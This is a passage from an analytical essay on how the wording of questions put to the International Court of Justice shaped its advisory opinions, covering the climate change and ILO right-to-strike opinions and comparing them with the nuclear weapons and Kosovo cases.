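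The Court read question (a) very broadly. Because the words "under international law" were unqualified, it took the Assembly to be asking about all of international law. The introductory list supported this reading, since its items come from different fields. The Court found no territorial limit, because the Assembly had referred to the global climate. The conduct at issue was everything states do or fail to do that results in harm to the climate from greenhouse gases, including how they deal with private businesses. The Court specified at paragraph 94 that this covers producing fuels as well as consuming them. One of the judges had asked participants what international law requires of states where companies extract fossil fuels, and most of those who replied said that the duties did not fall on consumers alone.

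The Court described only existing law and declined to say when each obligation had begun. The timing matters a great deal for the states that industrialised first, because about 58 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions up to 2019 occurred before 1990, according to the scientific estimates quoted at paragraph 149 of the opinion. Whether a state was bound at the time depends on when a treaty entered into force, when a customary rule emerged and perhaps when governments understood the science. The Court left these questions to future cases against particular states.

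The Court then selected the "most directly relevant" law, a phrase from its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It included everything on the Assembly's list in some form, and added the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the duty to cooperate, and treaties on the ozone layer, biodiversity and desertification. At paragraph 125 it said that the Assembly had referred to these last treaties in the introduction to its questions, but they appear only in the preamble. The mistake did not affect the result, but it suggests that the judges gave the preamble much the same weight as the questions when selecting the law.

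Some participants wanted the Court to apply the polluter-pays principle, which the Assembly had not mentioned. The Court declined because it found that the climate treaties do not contain the principle and that states have not accepted it as a rule between themselves. It used several other principles, including precaution and fairness between generations, only as guides to interpreting the rules.

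### Whether the climate treaties displace other law

Some participants argued that the Court should look only at the climate treaties. They relied on *lex specialis*, the maxim that a specific rule prevails over a general one. They said the treaties were careful compromises, and that states would lose what they had bargained for if the Court added duties from customary law or human rights. If this argument had succeeded, the Court would have left most of the Assembly's list out of its answer.

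The Court rejected the argument that the climate treaties displace general international law (paragraphs 162 to 171). It took its test from the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of experts that codifies international law. Under that test, one rule displaces another on the same subject only if there is an actual inconsistency between them or a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. The Court found no inconsistency. It also found no such intention, because the framework convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules in their preambles, and the negotiators could have excluded the general law if they had wanted to.

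Some states made the same argument under question (b). They claimed that the Paris Agreement's own arrangements for harm and compliance replace the ordinary rules on what a state owes after breaking the law. Their best evidence was the parties' decision, when they adopted the Agreement, that its article on loss and damage "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The Court accepted that the article gives nobody a claim, but this does not remove liability that exists under other rules. The Court also noted that several states had formally declared, when they joined the treaties, that the general rules would continue to apply.

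The wording helped, though probably less than the sponsors hoped. Participants who opposed the *lex specialis* argument pointed to the range of instruments in the resolution. The Court recorded this point but based its own reasoning on the treaties, and the Assembly could not have changed their meaning by listing other rules beside them. The list did make it much harder to argue that the Assembly had asked only about the climate treaties.

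The practical effect is greatest for states outside the treaties. The customary duties bind them too, so they have to show that their policies meet those duties, perhaps by cooperating as closely as a party would. It is less clear whether parties meet the customary duties just by complying with the treaties. In its summary at the head of the opinion, the Court says that compliance with the treaties "suggests" substantial compliance with custom. Papadaki, relying partly on a joint declaration by four judges, reads the opinion as a whole to mean that the customary duties are broader, so complying with the treaties is not automatically enough.

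### Due diligence

The most important of these customary rules is the duty to prevent transboundary harm. Some participants argued that it covers only direct damage by one state to another, such as fumes crossing a border, and not a worldwide process to which everybody contributes. The Court answered with a passing remark from paragraph 29 of its nuclear weapons opinion, and that remark became one of the main supports for its climate opinion. The obligation recognised there extends to "areas beyond national control", so it could not be confined to neighbours.

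The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. The Court assesses that risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. The harm can come from many activities together, so a state cannot avoid the duty by showing that its own share is small.

Once the duty applies, a state must act with due diligence. It does not have to succeed. It must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm as far as possible, and it breaks the law if it fails to take measures that were within its power. At paragraphs 280 to 300 the International Court of Justice describes what this involves:

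- A state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and has to be vigilant in making them work.
- It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. New knowledge can make the standard more demanding.
- International standards count, and some of them may be non-binding.
- A state with more money and expertise must do more, but a poor state must still do what it can.
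- Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay where the damage could be serious or irreversible.
- Before particularly significant projects go ahead, the state must have their effect on emissions assessed, and it must sometimes notify and consult other states.

What all this requires normally depends on the state and the situation, but the Court thought it could set a general level for climate change. It called the standard "stringent" (paragraph 138) because the risk is "indisputably established" and affects all states (paragraph 137). The judges had solid grounds for saying so, since the participants agreed that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were the best available science, and governments approve the summaries of those reports line by line. A group of the panel's authors had also met the judges a week before the hearings. The high standard was much easier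 to defend because nobody in the courtroom disputed the danger.

The Court applied the same standard to the Paris Agreement, under which each party writes its own national climate plan. It rejected some participants' argument that the content of these plans is entirely discretionary. It held that each party must do its utmost to make its plan reflect its highest possible ambition, and that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It is hard to see how a court would enforce the second requirement against any single party, since a shortfall in the total would not be enough to identify whose plan was too weak.

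### Private companies and fossil fuels

Companies emit most greenhouse gases, and international law does not usually treat a company's conduct as an act of the state. Some participants therefore concluded that states could not be responsible for those emissions. The Court replied at paragraph 428 that the company's conduct does not need to be attributed to the state, because the state has its own duty to regulate companies under its jurisdiction. If it fails to take the necessary measures to limit their emissions, it can be responsible for that failure, which is its own act.

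Paragraph 427 drew more public attention than any other. It said that a state's failure to take appropriate action against emissions may be an internationally wrongful act. Its examples were the production and consumption of fossil fuels, licences to explore for them, and subsidies. By using the word "may", the Court stopped short of holding that every new licence is illegal. It added that the wrongful act is the breach of an obligation, not the emissions themselves. Whether a government acted wrongfully in approving an oil field would depend on everything else it was doing, its resources and the assessment it made beforehand.

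Even so, this was a considerable result for the sponsors, because the resolution does not mention fossil fuels. They had asked about protection from emissions in general, and the Court traced the emissions back to the decisions that lead to them. A question that named oil and coal might well have failed to win consensus.

### The general answer to question (b)

The broad reading of question (a) produced a long list of duties. On question (b) the Court's interpretation mostly removed things.

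The Court first excluded liability without a breach. The Assembly had asked about states that "have caused significant harm", and some participants took this to include harm from lawful acts. The Court held at paragraph 105 that "legal consequences" is a term from the law of state responsibility, where consequences follow only from a wrongful act. The words "under these obligations" supported the same reading. So although the Assembly asked about states that caused harm, the operative clause covers states that breached an obligation. The two groups overlap, but a state that emitted a great deal before it had any obligation belongs only to the first.

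The Court declined to identify any responsible state or group of states. It said at paragraph 106 that the Assembly wanted the consequences "in a general manner". Deciding who had broken the law would raise complex questions of causation and shared responsibility, which a court could settle only case by case. The Court drew no legal conclusion from the emissions figures it quoted, which show that developed countries accounted for 57 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry from 1850 to 2019, and the least developed countries for 0.4 per cent.

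Small island states fared worst in this part of the opinion, although they were the only group of countries named in the questions. At paragraph 109 the Court said that the rules on state responsibility do not vary with the category of the injured state, so specially affected states have in principle the same remedies as any other. It accepted that rising seas threaten the maritime zones of some island states and even their existence, but held at paragraph 110 that these matters "do not fall within the scope of question (b)". It dealt with them under question (a) instead, where it helped the islands by saying that once a state exists, losing one of its constituent elements, such as territory, would not necessarily end its statehood. Judge Tomka complained that the Court gave no reasons for this conclusion.

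The Court said that whether peoples and individuals can bring claims depends on the particular treaty. Papadaki points out that the Court left "future generations" out of its list of the terms on which the meaning of question (b) depended.

Under the framework the Court set out, a state in breach must still perform its duty, stop the wrongful conduct, offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require, and make full reparation where the claimant can prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. The Court said that this link is not impossible to prove for climate damage, but that courts should not presume it. It also said that an injured state may sue one wrongdoer without suing the others, and that science can establish each state's total contribution. Since the duties are owed to all states, even an uninjured state may demand that a violation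 stop, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. These findings would help a claimant, but it would still need a court with jurisdiction over the state it wanted to sue.

### Judge Yusuf's objection

Judge Yusuf voted with his colleagues but wrote a separate opinion accusing them of "extreme formalism" and of producing a "scholarly dissertation". According to Papadaki, he argued that the Court had reformulated the questions, although it said it was only interpreting them. He concluded from the wording of question (b) and from where the request came from that the Assembly wanted to know what follows when certain states break their obligations and thereby harm more vulnerable and less developed states. In his view, the Court replaced this with a question about what follows when any state breaks any obligation towards any other.

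Many governments had expected more from the Court. More than 45 African states took part in the proceedings, and Verfassungsblog reports that their submissions stressed the responsibility of high-emitting states for past emissions. ODI's working paper *Operationalising climate justice* also finds that the Court could have given much more detail and direction.

The best reply to Yusuf starts from the Court's own account of due diligence. Whether a state has broken that duty depends on what it knew, what means it had and what measures it took, and the answer may change from one decade to the next. The Court had no record of these facts for any state. Developed countries have different histories, so a finding against all of them would have held some responsible on the evidence against others. None of them had agreed to have the Court decide its liability either. In the Wall case the Court could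 be specific because it was dealing with one structure and one government. The wording of question (b) also supports the Court, since the Assembly described the victims in some detail but said only that the offending states had caused harm.

Papadaki also defends generality itself, arguing that it has made the opinion easier to use. Within a year, the International Law Commission was relying on the opinion in new projects on due diligence and on compensation. But she admits that generality has a drawback. The Commission's first report on due diligence praises the opinion for clarifying the factors that matter, but in her view the report does not yet clearly establish what they are.

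This reply justifies the Court's refusal to name states better than it justifies its treatment of the islands. The Court could have explained what "specially affected" means without accusing anyone. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, whether a breach "specially affects" a state helps decide whether that state counts as injured, and only an injured state can claim reparation for itself. It would have been useful to know whether a low-lying island meets that test simply because of its geography. The Court instead said that such states have the same remedies as other injured states, which is true but assumes that they have already qualified. Yusuf's charge seems fair here, because the phrase makes almost no difference to the answer. The Court might also have taken up Vanuatu's suggestion and described, in general terms, a pattern of conduct that would be unlawful, as it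 nearly did for fossil fuels in paragraph 427.

Judge Nolte, by contrast, worried that the Court had risked raising "false hopes" by not being clear enough about how difficult climate lawsuits would be.

### The General Assembly's response in 2026

After the opinion went back to the General Assembly, Vanuatu led the drafting of a follow-up resolution. This time the Assembly did not reach consensus, and on 20 May 2026 it adopted resolution 80/263 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions and 16 members not voting, according to the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026). IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* lists the eight opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen.

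In the resolution, the Assembly welcomes the opinion, calls on states to comply with the obligations the Court identified, and asks the Secretary-General for a report. In UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), Vanuatu's representative said the text came out of eleven rounds of consultations over four months, and assured delegates that it did not assign responsibility to any state or replace the climate treaties.

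Saudi Arabia said that it respected the Court but objected to the draft. It argued that the Assembly had no legal basis for following up the implementation of advisory opinions, because they are not binding. It also thought the draft gave the impression of new obligations beyond those agreed in the climate negotiations, quoted selectively from the outcomes of those negotiations, and contained language on energy that lacked international consensus. When introducing its amendments, it said that states are bound in accordance with the instruments to which they have consented. This is close to the *lex specialis* argument that the Court had unanimously rejected ten months earlier.

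Its amendments were among four proposed by a group of mostly oil-producing states. Kuwait wanted to delete a paragraph that would keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda. Algeria's complaint was harder to dismiss as obstruction. It said the draft dwelt on cutting emissions and had no operative paragraph on the money developed countries must provide, although the Court had confirmed that this duty is also binding. China co-sponsored Algeria's amendment. Vanuatu had said when it introduced the draft that the same proposals had failed to win enough support during the consultations, and it had asked for a single vote on all four. IISD reports that the Assembly rejected two amendments before it adopted the resolution. Algeria abstained on the final text.

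The sponsors had made concessions as well. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) welcomed the resolution but called it flawed, because the follow-up may not assess whether states are complying or determine who is responsible. Vanuatu's counsel, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, was more positive. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who campaigned for the opinion, quote her view that the resolution creates a framework for addressing aspects of climate harm that the Court had left to political actors. The resolution does not bind states either, though Northeastern University School of Law sees it as states affirming what they believe international law requires. Such statements can count as evidence of customary law, which may be one reason Saudi Arabia contested the wording so closely.

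## The 2023 question on the right to strike

On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body of the International Labour Organization (ILO) asked the International Court of Justice, "Is the right to strike of workers and their organizations protected under" Convention No. 87? This 1948 treaty, the Freedom of Association and Protection of the Right to Organise Convention, never mentions strikes. The ILO's yes-or-no question concerned only this treaty, whereas the climate request earlier that year had covered the whole of international law.

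The Court said yes on 21 May 2026, by ten votes to four. It said almost nothing about what the right includes.

### The dispute between employers and workers

Employers and workers sit alongside governments in the ILO. Its executive, the Governing Body, has 28 members from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. Governments report on how they apply the conventions they have ratified, and a committee of 20 independent lawyers, the Committee of Experts, reviews the reports. A committee of governments, employers and workers then discusses selected cases at the ILO's annual conference.

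In 1959 the Committee of Experts suggested that a ban on strikes might conflict with Convention No. 87. By 1992 it had concluded that Article 3, which lets workers' organisations organise their own "activities", covers strikes. It also told governments which restrictions on strikes were acceptable.

Employers' representatives have challenged this since 1989. *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023), a background report by the ILO's secretariat, sets out their case. They argued that neither the Convention's words nor its drafting history supports a right to strike, and that the Committee has no authority to create one. Their international organisation complained that the Committee found restrictions on strikes incompatible with the Convention in 90 to 98 per cent of the cases it examined. The workers replied that the Convention must be read in light of its purpose,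 and that supervising a treaty requires interpreting it.

In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases about the right to strike, and the conference committee examined no cases at all that year. The committee has since avoided the subject in its conclusions on Convention No. 87.

### From two questions to one

Article 37 of the ILO's Constitution provides that disputes over the interpretation of its conventions "shall be referred for decision" to the International Court of Justice. The ILO had used this procedure six times, all between 1922 and 1932. In July 2023 the workers' group asked to use it again and proposed two questions, which are reproduced in the dossier on the Court's website. One was the question the Governing Body eventually adopted. The other was whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find a right to strike in the Convention and to specify "certain elements concerning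 the scope" of that right, including its limits. The secretariat had put forward the same two questions in 2014, when it thought the Court would have to answer both to settle the dispute.

The employers did not want to go to the Court and proposed instead that the ILO's conference negotiate a protocol to the Convention setting out the scope and limits of the right to strike. This would have dealt with the details that mattered most in practice and let the people affected by the rules write them. But years of talks had already failed, and ITUC (2023), the international trade union confederation, recalled that the workers had warned that March that they "could not wait much longer". A protocol would also have bound only the states that ratified it, and negotiating one might have implied that the Convention did not already protect strikes.

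A group of governments, including all 27 members of the European Union, the United States and Brazil, then proposed the text that passed. The ILO's *GB.349bis/INS/1, paragraph 27* (2023) shows that they kept the question about the Convention and dropped the one about the Committee. In the preamble, they removed a reference to whether the Committee had exceeded its authority. They added a description of the Committee's role that the Governing Body had welcomed by consensus in 2014. According to this description, the Committee must determine the "legal scope, content and meaning" of conventions, but its opinions are not binding.

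The governments gave no reason in the resolution for dropping the question, but the added passage suggests one. The Governing Body had already agreed on a description of the Committee's role, and a question about that role would have reopened the agreement. A negative answer could also have cast doubt on the Committee's work on every other convention. Dropping the question probably helped win votes too, since a government could want a ruling on the Convention without defending everything the Committee had said about strikes.

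The resolution passed by 33 votes to 21, with 2 abstentions. If all the workers voted for it and all the employers against, governments favoured it by 19 to 7. The next day the Governing Body declined to put the employers' proposal on the agenda of the 2024 conference, and said it would consider follow-up once it had the Court's opinion.

The employers still saw the referral as a case about the Committee. IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope* described the Court's task as deciding whether the experts' guidance was the "sole legitimate ILO guidance" on strikes, although the Governing Body had just removed the question closest to that.

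### Why the Court did not widen the question

In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the International Court of Justice unanimously accepted jurisdiction. Because the question concerned one of the ILO's own conventions, it easily passed the scope-of-activities test that the World Health Organization's question had failed in 1996. One participant argued that the Court should refuse to answer because doing so would harm dialogue between employers and workers. The Court replied that the ILO's Constitution allows a referral and does not require members to exhaust internal procedures first.

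Other participants thought the question was too narrow. They said the deadlock had been about what the right to strike includes and who decides this, and they asked the Court to reformulate the question, as it had in the Alexandria case. Their description of the dispute was largely correct.

At paragraph 58 the Court nonetheless called the question "circumscribed and specific" and found no ambiguity to resolve. It noted that the Governing Body had deliberately left out a question about the Committee that was in the workers' original request. The Court said it would "substitute its assessment for that of the body requesting" the opinion if it restored that question.

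The Court used the requesting body's records here to justify keeping a narrow question, though in the Alexandria case it had used such records to justify a broader one. It had also read the Kosovo question narrowly, but there it could point only to things the General Assembly had never asked. A discarded draft is much better evidence for a narrow reading, because it shows that the requesting body considered the wider question and rejected it.

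### How the Court found the right in the Convention

The Court followed the customary rules for interpreting treaties, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out. Under Article 31, a court starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It also considers later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. Under Article 32, it may use the drafting history and other supplementary material to confirm the result, or to settle the meaning if the result is unclear or absurd.

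Convention No. 87 does not mention strikes, but the Court first held, at paragraph 68, that a treaty may cover a subject without naming it. Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities", and Article 10 defines these organisations by their aim of furthering and defending their members' interests. Workers strike to defend their interests, so a strike can be one of these activities. The Convention requires workers to respect national law and lets states decide how far its guarantees apply to the police and armed forces, but it does not exclude strikes. The Court added that the Convention's purpose is to protect freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and that strikes are one of the main tools workers use for this.

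Most parties to the Convention had accepted the supervisory bodies' view that it protects strikes, but several had challenged that view over the years, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in the proceedings. The Court concluded at paragraph 87 that, because of this opposition, later practice did not establish an agreement.

The Court then found a common understanding another way, through the two main human rights covenants of 1966. The covenant on economic and social rights expressly protects the right to strike, and the one on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, which its monitoring committee has long taken to include strikes. Nearly every party to Convention No. 87 has joined both. Only the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia have joined neither, so the Court checked their positions one by one. For Saint Lucia, it relied on finding no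 sign that the government had objected.

The Court's reliance on other treaties is the least convincing part of its reasoning. A government can accept a right to strike under one treaty and deny that another treaty contains it. Switzerland had joined the economic covenant without a reservation about strikes, yet it told the Court that Convention No. 87 does not protect them. If open disagreement prevents the Court from finding an agreement in practice, it is hard to see why disagreement should matter so much less when the evidence comes from other treaties. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepts the outcome but questions how the Court dealt with state consent. However, the argument from the text does not depend on the covenants and could probably have supported the answer alone.

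The Court used most of the supplementary material to confirm its reading. It cited the practice of the majority of parties, along with human rights treaties and rulings from Africa, the Arab states, Europe and the Americas. It also gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, including the Committee of Experts, though it said it was not obliged to follow them.

### The four dissenters and the 1948 record

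Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against the answer. A central disagreement was over the Convention's drafting history. The majority called it "inconclusive", but Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World Unite and Strike* reports that several judges, including Tomka, disagreed. The employers had argued that this history showed no intention to protect strikes, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

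Good evidence supports that argument. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor suggested asking how far the right to strike was protected, but the United Nations left strikes out when it passed the subject to the ILO. The ILO's secretariat then sent governments a questionnaire that raised strikes only in connection with public officials. The Netherlands and Norway replied that the right to strike in general should be kept separate. In 1948 the secretariat reported that several governments had emphasised that the Convention concerned "only" freedom of association "and not" the right to strike, and it agreed with them. It expected the conference to take up strikes under another agenda item, on conciliation and arbitration.

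The majority replied that nearly all the governments had been answering a question about public officials, and that very few had said anything about strikes in general. The clause that the secretariat dropped would have said that giving officials freedom of association did not prejudge whether they could strike. Dropping that disclaimer does not show that the drafters excluded a right to strike. Still, the record suggests that governments were postponing the subject, and it offers little support for the idea that they meant to protect strikes in 1948. Tomka and the others had a reasonable case, but it succeeds only if the drafting history can outweigh the broad word "activities". Some participants had asked the Court to give that history special importance because employers, workers and governments had negotiated the Convention together, but the Court refused at paragraph 64.

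### What the narrow question settled

The ILO got a clear answer to a question that had divided it for more than thirty years. The operative clause repeats the Governing Body's words almost exactly, so readers can see that the Court answered the question it was asked. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, called the opinion historically significant. According to PBS's *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*, 158 countries have ratified the Convention, and trade agreements refer to it. The labour lawyer Paul van der Heijden told reporters that the decision would matter "when you go to court".

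The narrow yes-or-no question was also risky for the workers. It left little room for compromise, and a "no" would have removed the legal basis for decades of the Committee's comments on strikes.

The Court's "yes" leaves much of the practical dispute unresolved. At paragraph 140, the Court said its conclusion did not determine the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right. A government that bans all strikes will now find it very hard to claim to comply with the Convention. But many disputes concern partial restrictions, such as those on public officials or essential services, and the Court gave no test for which of these are lawful. In 2023 the employers said they acknowledged a right to strike and wanted negotiations to settle its scope and limits, and they can still hold that position after the opinion.

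The authority of the Committee of Experts is less certain. The Court refused to restore the question about it, but still had to decide how much weight to give the Committee's reading of the Convention. It gave that reading "great weight", which was more than the employers wanted, but only on whether the right exists. It did not endorse the Committee's detailed rulings on particular restrictions.

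It is also unclear whether the answer is binding. The secretariat's draft resolution had acknowledged the "final and binding nature" of the opinion. The governments replaced this with a reminder that Article 37 provides for referral "for decision". The French text uses *appréciation*, which is closer to "assessment". The Court quoted Article 37 but did not say what legal force its answer has.

### The opinion returns to the ILO

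Third World Network reports that, after the Court delivered its opinion, the ILO's secretariat said the Governing Body would consider the opinion and any follow-up at its 358th session in November 2026. The Governing Body was meeting by mid-November, when WAFA's *ILO Governing Body unanimously adopts decision on enhanced development cooperation programme* (2026) reported a decision on aid to Palestine. It is not yet clear what the Governing Body decided about strikes.

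It could leave the scope of the right to the Committee of Experts, return to the employers' idea of a protocol, or ask the Court a further question about limits. The conference committee could also start drawing conclusions about strikes again, since the Court has rejected the employers' argument that the Convention does not cover them. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) called the opinion a turning point but "most likely not an end point".

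## How much of each answer was due to the wording

The five requests came from three bodies over thirty years, and the Court treated their wording in very different ways.

| Request | Type of question | Key words | What the Court did with them | What it answered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization, 1993 | Legality | "international law including the WHO Constitution" | Took them to mean the legality of nuclear weapons in general | Nothing, for lack of jurisdiction | Whether use is lawful; what members owe the Organization |
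| General Assembly, 1994 | Legality | "permitted", "threat or use", "in any circumstance" | Gave "permitted" no weight and looked for possible exceptions | Generally unlawful; states must negotiate disarmament | Extreme self-defence |
| General Assembly, 2008 (Kosovo) | Legality | "by the Provisional Institutions", "in accordance with" | Decided for itself who the authors were and looked only for a prohibition | The declaration broke no rule | Statehood, recognition, any right to secede |
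| General Assembly, 2023 (climate) | Obligations and legal consequences | "under international law", "legal consequences", "specially affected" | Read the first question broadly and the second in general terms | Detailed duties; general rules on responsibility | Which states broke the law, and since when |
| International Labour Organization, 2023 | Whether one treaty protects a right | "protected under" Convention No. 87 | Kept them as written | Yes | Content and limits of the right |

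The answers mostly stay close to the questions, which could be due to the wording or to something else. The law may have allowed no other answer, or the judges may have been unable to agree on anything more. The Court may also have wanted to avoid an issue, or to address one, and found support for that in the wording. One way to test these explanations is to ask whether a differently worded question, put to the same judges, would have changed the result, the scope of the opinion, or only the reasoning.

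### The requesting body's field

The two nuclear weapons requests are the best evidence that the wording matters. The same fourteen judges ruled on both on the same day, under the same law, but answered the General Assembly's request and refused the World Health Organization's. The law on nuclear weapons cannot explain the difference, because the Court refused the Organization's request before considering that law. The judges' disagreements about that law cannot explain it either, because the eleven who voted to refuse split seven to four over extreme self-defence in the General Assembly's case.

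The questions differed in how they fitted the bodies that asked them. Some states argued that the Assembly, too, may ask only about matters connected with its own work. The ICJ (1996, para. 11) replied that it did not matter whether they were right, because the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and expressly mentions disarmament.

The possibility that the Court wanted to avoid the World Health Organization's question is harder to rule out. Pomerance (2005), in *The ICJ's Advisory Jurisdiction and the Crumbling Wall*, noted that the judges already had the General Assembly's parallel request before them. They could therefore refuse the WHO and still address the legality of nuclear weapons. If the General Assembly had never asked, some of them might have looked harder for a connection with health. Still, the Court would probably have answered a question about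 the WHO's own tasks, though that answer would not have told the sponsors what they wanted to know.

### Matters that nobody asked about

The Court's treatment of legal consequences is also fairly good evidence that the wording mattered. In the Kosovo case, one reason it gave for not discussing statehood or recognition was that the Assembly had not asked about legal consequences. In the strike case, it relied on the Governing Body's decision to drop a question. Broader questions would probably have widened both opinions without changing the answers to the original ones.

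This is easiest to see in the strike case. The judges divided over how to interpret the Convention. UN News reported that Judge Xue called the majority's ruling "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". If the Governing Body had also asked about the Committee of Experts, that disagreement would have been the same, but the Court would have had to say whether the Committee could define the limits of the right to strike, or explain why it would not.

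Asking for legal consequences does not guarantee a specific answer. The climate opinion contains only general rules, unlike the Namibia and Wall opinions. The obvious explanation is that the climate request named no state, but the background also differed. Pomerance quotes a resolution of October 2003 in which the Assembly demanded that Israel "stop and reverse" the wall because it contradicted international law, less than two months before asking the Court about the consequences. The Assembly had made no such finding about any state's emissions. A climate question that named the largest emitters might have drawn a more specific answer, but the Court might equally have declined to judge them without evidence about each one.

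The judges' need to agree may also explain some of the generality. Papadaki quotes Tomka's suggestion that "oracular pronouncements", such as the one on the survival of island states, may have helped the Court reach a unanimous opinion but weakened its authority. Papadaki gives more weight to how the Court read the questions. She thinks its broad reading moved the analysis away from the responsibility of particular groups of states and towards general statements.

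The wording of the first climate question mostly affected the scope of the answer. If the Assembly had asked only about the Paris Agreement, the Court would have had much less reason to discuss customary law or human rights. But states would have had the same duties, because those come from treaties and custom, not from the request.

In one clear counterexample, the Court unanimously declared a duty to negotiate disarmament, although the 1994 question did not ask about it. The preamble gave the Court some encouragement, but its wish to reach the issue seems to explain more than the text does. A drafter can probably count on the Court not to address the consequences of a breach unless asked, but it is less safe to assume that the Court will never declare an obligation it wasn't asked about.

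### "Permitted" against "prohibited"

The evidence that wording affected the answer is much weaker for "permitted", the word that caused the most argument in 1996. In the operative clause, the Court gives "the current state of international law" and "the elements of fact at its disposal" as its reasons for not deciding about extreme self-defence, and neither has to do with that word (ICJ, *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, 1996).

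The disagreement among the judges also matters. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* contrasts what all the judges agreed on with a "narrowly crafted majority" that arguably made the law look more uncertain. If the Assembly had written "prohibited" instead of "permitted", the law, the evidence and the judges would have been the same, so the different wording would probably have changed only the reasoning.

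The phrase "in any circumstance" probably affected the answer more. Without it, the opinion might have been narrower in scope and looked like a clearer victory for the sponsors, but even this is uncertain, since the nuclear powers would have argued self-defence anyway.

The phrase "in accordance with" in the Kosovo question mattered less than its critics suggest. If the Assembly had asked whether the declaration violated international law, the Court would have given the same answer, and Judge Simma would have had less to object to. As Simma pointed out, the Assembly's wording already confined the Court to a narrow part of the dispute, but the Court itself chose to narrow the question further.

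### Two other questions Serbia could have asked

Serbia could have asked directly whether Kosovo had a right to secede. In *Kosovo-The Questions Not Asked*, Pellet, who was counsel for France in the case, says he thinks Serbia avoided this question because the answer might have gone against it. He believes that a right to remedial secession exists and that Kosovo met the conditions for it. Serbia removed Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, suspended its Assembly in 1990 and then subjected Kosovo Albanians to systematic discrimination. On this view, the Court would have found against Serbia if it had been asked a broader question.

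That prediction is doubtful. Pellet himself concedes that he knows of no clear and undisputed precedent for such a right. According to paragraph 82 of the Kosovo opinion, the participants held "radically different views" on whether international law gives part of a state's population a right to separate from it. They also disagreed about whether Kosovo's circumstances would qualify, and almost all those who relied on the right did so only as a secondary argument. So the Court might have said that the law was unsettled, as it had about extreme self-defence, or it might have adopted Pellet's fallback position, that international law neither prohibits nor encourages secession but takes note of it once a new state is effective. The scope of the opinion would certainly have been different, but nobody can say with much confidence what the Court would have found.

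The other possibility was to ask whether the Constitutional Framework gave the Provisional Institutions the power to declare independence. This would have been safer for Serbia than the question it asked. The Court could not have disposed of it by finding that someone else had made the declaration, and given the limits on the institutions' powers, the answer would very likely have been "no". But that answer would have been modest, since it would have left open whether anyone else could declare independence, and the question might have attracted fewer votes in the General Assembly.

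Serbia's wording could have changed the result only if it had asked about the institutions' powers. Naming them as the declaration's authors was not enough, because the Court treated the question of who made the declaration as its own to decide. The ICJ (2010, para. 54) quoted its 1962 remark that nobody should assume the Assembly wants to "fetter or hamper" it. Tomka (2010) replied in *Declaration of Vice-President Tomka* that the member states had about seven weeks to study Serbia's request, and that none of them disputed who had made the declaration.

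### Does the Court reformulate by principle or by convenience?

The Kosovo dispute rests on a more basic one about what entitles the Court to change a question at all. Kammerhofer (2010), in *Begging the Question*, pointed out that the Court justified its power to depart from a question by saying that it had done so before. He thought this hid the issue of whether it was legally entitled to. The published version (2011) reviews the earlier cases and concludes that the Court may interpret a question but not change it. That version relies on Article 107 of the Rules of Court, which lists what an advisory opinion must contain, including the reply to the question put to the Court.

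He is right that repetition alone does not justify a practice, but his solution has problems. The judges write the Rules themselves, so a provision about the contents of an opinion is a rather weak basis for limiting their powers. People also disagree about where interpretation ends and change begins. The majority thought that replacing "in accordance with" by "did not violate" was an interpretation, but Simma disagreed. Koroma's similar distinction between reformulating a question and replacing it is no easier to apply. In the 1982 case, a strict ban would also have left the committee with an accurate answer that was of no use to it.

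Pellet defends the Court's refusal to discuss secession on the principle that it must answer the question an authorised body asks, "no more and no less". He quotes another international lawyer, Weller, who wrote that Serbia may have miscalculated but that the Court was hardly to blame. Yet by Pellet's own account the Court did not fully follow this principle, because it said more than it needed to about who made the declaration, and arguably about resolution 1244.

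Other critics doubt that the Court relied much on principle. *Misplaced Boldness* (Waters, 2013) calls the Kosovo opinion "a masterpiece of avoidance". *ICJ Discretionary Powers* (Asaad, 2025) argues that the Court was inconsistent, broadening the question in some places and narrowing it in others. Tomka made the most serious charge, writing that there was no need to adjust the question, "if only for the outcome sought".

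Convenience can be used to explain almost any answer. If the Court answers narrowly, it was avoiding an issue, and if it answers broadly, it was reaching for one. To test the claim, one would need to know what the judges wanted before they read the question, and they deliberate in secret. Avoidance also doesn't explain why the Court answered the Kosovo question at all. Five judges voted to refuse, and *Separate opinion of Judge Keith*, written by one of them, explains that the Court should have used its discretion to refuse. A majority that only wanted to stay out of the dispute could have joined them.

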